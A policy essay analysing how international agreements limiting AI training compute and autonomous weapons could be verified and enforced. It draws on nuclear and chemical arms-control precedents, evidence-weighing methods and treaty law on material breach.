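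The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, considers a ban on all military AI infeasible because lawful use is so common, but thinks states could restrict particular uses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another American think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good objection to a treaty capping AI as a whole, but a weaker one to a compute limit, which involves counting one of those inputs, much as nuclear inspectors count uranium that mostly fuels power stations.

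*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Baker (2023), who expected in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems in AI verification to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Two years later, he and his colleagues at RAND found that the technical methods were not ready. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

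### Detection goals in nuclear inspection

The IAEA decides beforehand how large a diversion of nuclear material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this amount, called a significant quantity, as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

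| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The estimated times for converting nuclear material into bomb parts assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made the bomb's other parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA rule that inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time the conversion would take.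 Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal, which takes less time to convert, much more often than low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors have two goals at each site. They must be able to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over a whole accounting period, even a little at a time, and they must check often enough to notice if someone removes that much at once. For a country as a whole, planners can also set a required probability of detection.

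Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium allows for manufacturing losses. It is often mistaken for the amount in one bomb or the minimum needed for one. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its members.

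A compute agreement would also need to set a quantity, a time and a probability. But a chip keeps performing FLOP for as long as it runs, so the quantity of chips that matters depends on the time. An H100 running at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak speed would take about 29,000 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a violator could use 29,000 H100s for one day or 1,000 for 29 days. The longer inspectors wait between checks, the fewer missing chips they can safely overlook.

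| Time between checks | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 4,200 | 4.2 million |
| 30 days | 980 | 980,000 |
| 90 days | 330 | 330,000 |

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 90 days between register updates. If inspectors checked only that often, they would have to notice 330 missing chips. Checking 3,000 random serial numbers from a register of one million would give them a 63 per cent chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing.

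This calculation derives a detection goal from a limit, but states have not agreed on a compute limit. The IAEA's uranium quantities have stayed the same since its first glossary in 1980, because the amount of material in a bomb has a physical basis. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes the relationship between compute and performance as unpredictable. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If bomb design improved at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart cite for AI, the IAEA's 8 kg quantity for plutonium would fall to 300 grams in three years.

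The literature has no accepted substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten give a satellite threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this is the amount of compute a search can detect rather than the amount it needs to detect. Wasil and colleagues want "early and reliable warning signs", meaning detection before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, but they do not quantify "early" or "reliable".

Autonomous weapons would be harder still to fit into such a scheme. A single drone that selects its own targets could kill a bystander, while a surprise attack on an air force might require thousands of drones, so the significant quantity would depend on which harm states most wanted to prevent. Making a remotely controlled drone autonomous may take only as long as loading new software, which would be too fast for any schedule of inspections to detect in time.

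### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), no technical expert had calculated either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, given that inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that required intrusive checks.

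Suppose a country had 100 suspicious tremors in a year, and one was a secret nuclear test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If better instruments cut the list to 20 tremors, three inspections would give them a 15 per cent chance. The better instruments would raise the chance of finding the test more than the four disputed inspections would, but governments would still have to decide whether 15 per cent was enough.

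Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies the lesson to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting it. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network layouts, usage figures and details of the training run. The same data could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work.

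A government that fears this exposure will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use the doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Daley expects AI to speed up this cycle, because software that gets better at spotting a forbidden run also gets better at inferring secrets from harmless-looking records, some of which may be years old by then.

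Electricity meters illustrate the conflict between access and secrecy. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's consumption. That measurement would reveal little about the operator's methods, but it would also be a poor guide to what the chips did, because it would include cooling and other equipment. Precise readings may require redesigned servers with a sensor for each of thousands of chips.

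Daley takes an older example, biology, from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, though Daley acknowledges that disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

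It is less certain that the cycle keeps getting worse. In the 1963 talks, governments disagreed about how much doubt was acceptable, but the talks don't show that better monitoring made agreement harder. The later history of the test ban partly suggests the opposite. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that diplomats later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has a monitoring system of 337 facilities. Better instruments helped produce the treaty but did not resolve the political disagreements, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999 (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, *Signed but Not Sealed*, 2026).

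Votkinsk is also evidence that the cycle can be stopped. For years, American inspectors lived beside the missile plant there, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But both governments wanted that agreement. Daley assumes a similar shared interest and says his argument does not establish it. If one side expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to warn the other, however discreet the monitoring was.

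### Checks that reveal less

Inspectors need less access to answer a narrow question. They can more easily protect secrets when checking whether any run at a site exceeded 10^24 FLOP than when checking whether a laboratory is developing dangerous AI. Daley wants monitoring channels to have what he calls filterability, meaning that they keep the compliance answer separate from all other information and let the inspected state verify what they collected, stored and passed on. The trusted cluster that reruns training segments and reports little more than pass or fail is one attempt to achieve this.

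Altmann's sealed attack records protect secrets by delaying their release. Delay would protect target-recognition software less, because the software stays sensitive for as long as the drones that carry it are in service.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of individual chips or servers, much as inspectors monitored the gate at Votkinsk. Those inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but data traffic has no such visible limit. The paper presents its fingerprints of that traffic only as raw evidence of how an operator used its compute, so inspectors would still need other methods to show that the declared work was correct and lawful.

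The evidence that such methods protect secrets is limited. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information if inspectors ask often enough. If a laboratory had to confirm every week that it was running no large job, the weeks without a confirmation would reveal its development schedule. Daley considers some leakage unavoidable and expects his measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

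Who receives the data also matters. The IAEA must take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body would instead pass all its declarations, inspection results and monitoring data to the United States and China. Neither country would have to rely on an international body's conclusions, but each would receive a detailed record of the other's computing. Daley expects governments to resist such exposure.

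He also wants experts to test evasion methods before negotiators take fixed positions, with agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was true, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Joint tests could narrow a similar dispute over hidden chips or split training runs, provided both governments trusted the testers.

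### What the Uppsala database shows

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days analysing it at an online event. One team's article, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, a much longer period than its title suggests. The team sorted them into four levels of oversight:

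- An independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- States report on themselves, and nobody checks.
- States can raise concerns with one another, but no binding procedure follows.
- The agreement provides for no oversight.

The last group is the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent of the total. A heading in the article gives the figure as 40 per cent of all regulated weapons, but that is a different quantity, since one agreement can cover several kinds of weapon. Wan and colleagues also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

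An AI agreement without inspectors would therefore not be unusual. Wan and colleagues classify the oversight that agreements provide for, but do not measure how often parties obeyed them, so the 40 per cent figure does not show that such agreements fail. The figure also gives a minor nineteenth-century agreement the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the data contain no direct precedent for a compute limit. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline in verification to a loss of mutual trust. This is plausible, but a count by decade cannot separate the effect of trust from that of other changes after the Cold War.

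Andersson Sundén and colleagues' *Signed but Not Sealed*, a second analysis of the database, bears on Daley's argument. It finds no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, agreements with more mechanisms had slightly higher ratification rates. This is weak evidence against the fear that intrusive checks drive states away, because the database includes only concluded agreements, not those that negotiators abandoned, such as the comprehensive test ban of 1963.

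The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure, since one visit to a secret laboratory may be more intrusive than ten exchanges of data. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues combine six factors for 31 agreements, including how much access inspectors get and whether they are independent. Users can change the weight of each factor to see how the ranking of the treaties changes. *Signed but Not Sealed* adds a reason for caution about AI in particular, which is that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules.

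*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral ones used an international body 47 per cent of the time. If Washington and Beijing followed the bilateral pattern, each would admit the other's inspectors, whom it had most reason to suspect of spying. For a multilateral treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring and site visits when something looks wrong.

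For autonomous weapons, Wan and colleagues recommend the route that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its supporters took negotiations out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, and into a separate process with voting and a two-year deadline. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, though not the United States, Russia or China. Wan and colleagues argue that it has still raised the reputational cost of using cluster munitions. An autonomous weapons treaty could begin the same way, but a compute limit could achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of the world's newer AI compute.

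## From suspicion to an official finding of breach

A government that suspects a breach has to convince others before it can expect them to act. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for preserving the evidence, asking the suspected state for an explanation, carrying out inspections, weighing the results, deciding whether a breach occurred and publishing the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, is the fullest existing model for moving from suspicion to an official finding of breach. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of it for their draft AI agreement. Autonomous weapons have no such procedure, and the text that experts adopted in Geneva in 2026 leaves investigations to individual states. The discussion of autonomous weapons below therefore applies the chemical weapons rules to a hypothetical treaty.

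### Preserving evidence and asking for an explanation

Evidence of either kind of breach can disappear within minutes, because an operator can delete a cluster's logs and a soldier can replace a drone's software. At a declared data centre, inspectors can seal copies of the logs before anyone suspects a breach. For an undeclared one, other states have only what their satellites and informants have already collected, unless the suspected state cooperates.

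Inspectors on site should have the operator save and seal a snapshot of the model's weights before anyone cuts the power, because losing power erases the chips' working memory, including any training since the last saved snapshot. After a drone strike, an accuser who holds the wreckage should quickly hand it to a neutral party. An agreement could make destroying requested records a breach in itself, so that a violator wouldn't gain by wiping them.

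Next, under Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation. Nobody can veto the question, and the other member must answer within 10 days. The member asking can also send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member governments and must forward it within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the council can have experts examine the evidence. A member that still has doubts after 60 days can request a special session of all the convention's members.

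Under the draft AI agreement, the suspected state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. Scher and colleagues made this deadline shorter than the one for chemical weapons because developments in AI spread quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long.

Many suspicions end at this stage, because declarations often contain honest mistakes. Failing to reply is as ambiguous as refusing access, but it violates the duty to reply and strengthens the case for an inspection.

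### Inspecting at short notice

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| Role of the council | Can stop it by a three-quarters vote | Must approve it by consensus |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The OPCW's director-general, excluding nationals of both states | Both states must approve the team |
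| People leaving the site | Exempt from inspection | Officials may inspect them |
| Main limit | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 20 inspections a year in any one country |

The chemical timetable looks slow because it allows time for bargaining. According to the convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The state must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the landing and bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours. A dispute over the perimeter's location can take another 72 hours. A table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006) shows that an inspection can end no later than 192 hours, or eight days, after the team's arrival.

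Once inside, inspectors work under what the convention calls managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples when the computers are logged off, but in a data centre the computers are what they came to examine. An AI agreement would therefore need a substitute, such as rerunning part of the work on a trusted cluster.

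The exemption for people leaving the site would also fail for AI, since an employee could carry model weights out on a drive. The draft closes this gap, but its 24-hour rule doesn't cover data that leaves by cable, so the site's outside connections would need monitoring from the moment of the council's call.

Private ownership could also delay inspections. When an American owner refuses a chemical inspection, officials need a warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, but a state may not use them to hide a violation. Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government could face a court hearing and a 24-hour deadline at the same time. A company's refusal would not prove that its government was cheating, but the government would have a much weaker defense if it made no effort to overcome the refusal.

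No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's inspection deadlines show what governments were willing to sign, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined violator.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an inspection goes ahead only if every member of its own council agrees, and that council begins with the United States and China. If the United States suspected a hidden cluster in China, China would have to approve the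 inspection.

The council also needs consensus to decide whether a violation occurred, so either government could block an official finding against itself. It could protect an ally as well, because inspections of other countries require both governments' votes.

Scher and colleagues defend the council's make-up as politically realistic, since no AI agreement would work without these two countries. Even with the veto, inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, and each government would keep its own intelligence effort and its access to the technical body's data. The veto matters most for undeclared sites, which are the main reason for having challenge inspections.

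Letting a suspected state vote on the council's call for inspection also gives a violator a way out. It would have a right to vote against the call, whereas turning inspectors away afterward would be a plain breach. Other states could draw their own conclusions from the vote, but they could not cite it as a violation.

Barring the accused from voting wouldn't work in a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. A larger council could adopt the chemical rule. Alternatively, the two governments could give each other a fixed number of inspections a year that neither could veto, perhaps five of the 20 that the draft allows. They would have to agree on the number, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1963, but the arrangement would remove the veto from some cases.

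### How strong the evidence has to be

Each step requires a different standard of proof. A reasonable doubt about compliance is enough to ask a question. An inspection intrudes on the suspected state, so it should require specific information about a place and a possible violation. A finding of clear breach requires evidence that leaves no serious doubt. The draft refers to "credible information" for an inspection but states only that the council "determines" a violation. Council members could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they had enough proof.

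Investigators can make such disagreements easier to discuss by estimating how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a violation divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. If a heat pattern is ten times as likely at a hidden AI cluster as at an innocent building, its ratio is 10. Multiplying the odds of a violation by the ratio gives the new odds.

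The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, investigators give a building a 1 per cent chance of hiding an illegal cluster, which makes the odds 1 to 99. They then receive the heat reading, with a ratio of 10, and an informant's report, with a ratio of 20:

1/99 × 10 × 20 = 200/99, or about 67 per cent

An inspection then produces a result with a ratio of 50:

200/99 × 50 = 10,000/99, or about 99 per cent

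Two fairly strong clues have left a one-in-three chance that the building is innocent. That would justify an inspection but not a finding.

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent. Suppose the informant never entered the building and was repeating a rumour that began with the heat reading. The informant's report then adds no evidence, and the probability before the inspection is 9 per cent instead of 67. The same inspection raises it to 83 per cent, which leaves a good deal of doubt.

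Sources can also depend on each other without anyone copying. A cryptocurrency mine would explain both a hot roof and a high electricity bill, so once investigators know about the heat, the bill adds little evidence. Two intelligence services that rely on the same defector have one source between them. Investigators therefore need to know where each report came from, which is often what an intelligence service most wants to keep secret.

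Governments may also start with different estimates of how likely a breach is. A rival that began at 10 per cent would reach 96 per cent after the first two clues, while a friendly state that began at 0.1 per cent would reach only 17 per cent. After the inspection, the rival would be at 99.9 per cent and the friendly state at 91 per cent. Shared evidence brings their estimates closer together, but an honest observer could still ask for more evidence.

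The same calculation applies to a refusal. If violators refused inspection 80 per cent of the time and innocent states 20 per cent, a refusal would have a ratio of 4 and would raise the probability of a violation from 67 to 89 per cent. A refusal is therefore much weaker evidence than the inspection would have been. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in 1993 and reached a finding without knowing what was inside the site.

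### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1990, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods from a reactor at Nyongbyon.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the two were like gloves that didn't match (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested several operations instead of one, but could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

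The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 two officials visited a building near the plant and saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden.

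Other pictures showed that North Korea had buried a second site under earth, removed its road and planted trees on top. Photographs taken before the burial preserved evidence of what was there. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) notes that the site resembled waste stores that the Soviet Union had helped its clients build.

Blix first asked for an informal visit. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, a measure the agency had never used for an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. Blix answered that putting military equipment in a building did not exempt it from inspection, and offered arrangements to protect legitimate secrets.

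The agency's Board of Governors then met in closed session to look at the laboratory results and the pictures. According to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the Board had never seen such a presentation, and the images were enough to persuade it. On 25 February it called, without a vote, for urgent access. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and four days later it said it could not receive inspectors.

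On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, according to the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Board reported both findings to the Security Council, 51 days after the request for a special inspection.

Neither finding included an accusation that North Korea was building a bomb. The Board could prove that North Korea had refused access it was obliged to give, so it did not have to prove what was underground. An AI agreement could work the same way if refusing a valid inspection were a breach in its own right. Every member could then check the fact behind the finding, and nobody would have to claim that a refusal proved an illegal training run.

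The finding was technically strong, but it did not get inspectors into the sites. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. According to WISE International, this was one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In a September letter quoted in a United Nations document, North Korea's atomic energy minister still insisted that the whole matter was a political issue created by the United States.

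The following May, North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. A deal with the United States later that year froze the plants. Yet the IAEA wrote, in its account of events up to January 2003, that it had never been able to verify North Korea's original declaration.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

In Syria, investigators could often establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but for years they struggled to get the authority to say who. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and nominally gave up its arsenal, but reports of attacks continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated them, but the International Peace Institute (2017) points out that the mission's mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

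The Security Council filled this gap in 2015 by creating a joint UN–OPCW investigation with the power to identify the attackers. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team.

In 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's. According to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigned for a tougher line, the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons and production sites. Syria did not meet the deadline.

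On 21 April 2021, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in the decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the OPCW had never done this to a member before. Syria kept all its obligations but could no longer vote, stand for election to the council or hold office in the organisation. According to a United Nations record, the suspension was to last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed the required measures. Syria Direct notes that the OPCW cannot expel a member, and that Russian and Chinese vetoes made further punishment by the Security Council unlikely.

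OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. The decision needed a two-thirds majority. The 87 votes were 85 per cent of those cast for or against, but only 64 per cent if abstentions are counted, and 45 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members. Naharnet's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* (2021) lists Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. Syria's representative said the decision encouraged terrorists, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021).

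These numbers don't show how many governments doubted the evidence, because some may have believed it but preferred not to quarrel with Syria or Russia. Roberts (2001) observes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to accept that it obliges them to punish someone. He adds that the accuser's record matters. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia and Afghanistan, which damaged trust in its later claims.

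An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same attribution problem. Investigators might prove that a drone chose its own target but still not know which army launched it, especially if both sides used the same model. Negotiators should therefore give investigators the power from the start to name those responsible. In Syria, four years passed between the Latamenah attacks and the suspension.

Both cases also show why the rules on publication need to be settled early. Under the chemical convention, the final report of a challenge inspection goes to every member, together with comments from the accuser and the accused. The IAEA must report non-compliance to all its members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The draft AI agreement does not require its council to publish a finding, and other members could hardly judge evidence that only Washington and Beijing had seen. One possible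 compromise is a closed session like the IAEA's in 1993, where governments examined the evidence without releasing it to the public.

### A training run can outpace the procedure

A large cluster could exceed a low compute limit before most of these steps were complete. At the draft's rate of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 10,000 H100-equivalents need

10^24 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

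and 100,000 need under 3 hours. The earlier estimates of three days and seven hours used a slower rate.

The next table shows how much training a cluster could do during each stage if it started when the clock did.

| Stage | Hours | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft: access after the council's call | 24 | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Draft: deadline for acknowledgement | 36 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13 × 10^24 |
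| Draft: clarification, then access | 144 | 5 × 10^24 | 51 × 10^24 |
| Chemical rules: notice to latest access | 120 | 4 × 10^24 | 43 × 10^24 |
| North Korea: request to finding | 1,224 | 44 × 10^24 | 440 × 10^24 |

The 144 hours do not include the council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. A state could save time by requesting an inspection without first asking for clarification. Even then, the larger cluster could pass the limit about eight times over before inspectors got in.

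Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the deadlines are too long when the limit is low and the cluster is large, so the procedure is better suited to smaller or slower violations. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would take nearly 12 days to pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and even a site with 100,000 would take about four months to pass a limit of 10^27.

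Autonomous weapons leave even less time, because an attack may last only minutes. An investigation that starts after the first strike may still prevent the next one if the state stops using the weapon while investigators work.

### Acting before the finding

This difference in speed is the argument for interim measures. A pause stops the possible harm while investigators find out whether there was a breach. Because it is meant to keep the situation from getting worse, it doesn't need the same proof as a final finding.

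Under the draft, the technical body can pause an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities. A government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it. The power-off rule covers declared clusters that nobody can verify. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and none of these rules provides for shutting down an undeclared site on suspicion alone.

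Elsewhere, the draft lets the head of the technical body tighten the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The parties could treat pauses the same way, with an immediate order that expires after, say, ten days. A violator could still disobey the order, but disobeying would be a breach that others could prove quickly.

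The measures differ in what they cost an innocent party:

| Measure | What it achieves | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealing logs and snapshots | Preserves evidence while work continues | Small, if the contents stay secret |
| Pausing one training run | Stops the suspected run; other work continues | Delay and idle chips |
| Powering off a cluster | Stops all computing there | Customers lose service too |
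| Suspending a weapon's autonomous mode | Prevents further attacks of the suspected kind | Forces may be weaker under jamming |

A modest suspicion should be enough to justify sealing evidence, because sealing it costs so little. Switching off a cluster should require stronger suspicion, because it costs far more. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour (a rate assumed for this example), keeping 100,000 of them idle for six days wastes about $29 million, not counting the harm to anyone who depends on their services.

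A simple rule gives a sense of when a pause is worthwhile. If *p* is the probability of a violation, the expected benefit of pausing exceeds the expected cost when

harm prevented ÷ cost of a needless pause > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If the probability of a breach is 67 per cent, a pause is justified when the harm it would prevent is at least half as large as the harm a mistaken pause would do. Once the informant turned out to be repeating a rumour, the same evidence supported a probability of only 9 per cent, and the harm prevented would have to be ten times as large. People who think a forbidden model could be catastrophic will therefore accept a pause on weak evidence, while those who think the limit is too strict will not, and the formula can show this disagreement but not resolve it.

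Weapons are harder to suspend because the accuser may be the enemy. A state at war has an interest in getting its opponent's drones grounded, and the opponent is unlikely to comply if it thinks the accusation is a trick. Suspending only the disputed mode, so that operators could still fly the drones by hand, would be a smaller demand. But people on the opponent's side could still die if jamming made manual control impossible.

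False alarms also do lasting damage. If governments ordered pauses whenever the probability of a breach reached 67 per cent, about one in three would hit an innocent operator. Companies would resist, and people might then disbelieve a real warning. A rival could also make accusations to delay a competitor's work or learn its secrets. Under the chemical convention, the council reviews whether a state abused its right to an inspection and can consider making it bear some of the cost. An AI agreement could go further and compensate operators for unnecessary pauses, with the accuser paying if it had withheld or invented evidence.

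## What international law lets other states do after a breach

General international law allows other governments to respond to an established breach in several ways short of force. It would apply to an AI agreement unless the parties wrote different rules into the text. The AI cases below are hypothetical.

| Response | Example | Who may use it | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfriendly act | Ending voluntary aid | Any state | It breaks no obligation to the violator |
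| Suspending or ending the treaty | No longer keeping to the compute limit oneself | The other parties | The breach is material |
| Countermeasure | Freezing a government's deposits despite a treaty that protects them | An injured state; for others the law is disputed | A prior demand and a proportionate, temporary response without force |
| Security Council measure | Sanctions that every UN member must apply | The Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |

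### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the rules on material breach. A state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty in a way the convention does not allow, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose (British foreign ministry edition, FCDO 1980).

The second form of material breach depends on how important the violated provision is, and the text sets no minimum size for the violation. A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be a material breach of a ban at 10^24, while a chip register that arrives three weeks late probably would not be. Turning away inspectors could also qualify. Scher and colleagues call verification a key part of their draft because the parties would not trust one another.

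If the treaty has only two parties, the victim of a material breach may suspend it, wholly or partly, or end it. With more parties, there are three possibilities:

- All the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

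The last rule suits arms control, where each state accepts a limit because the others do. Suppose one of 50 members of a compute agreement trains a forbidden model. An ally of the violator could block the unanimous vote needed to end the agreement, but it could not stop the other 48 members from each suspending their own obligations. The rule is meant to protect states that comply, but it could leave nobody bound by the limit.

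Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the other parties of its plan and its reasons, and normally wait at least three months for objections. In that time, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The convention allows a shorter wait in cases of "special urgency", which a government would surely claim here. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can request conciliation. Conciliation can take up to about 16 months if both sides appoint the conciliators on time, and its recommendations are not binding.

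Negotiators can avoid much of this delay by writing their own procedure into the treaty, since Article 60 of the Vienna Convention leaves a treaty's own rules on breach intact. They would have another reason to do so if the United States took part, because it signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. The United States accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, but it might not accept the exact deadlines.

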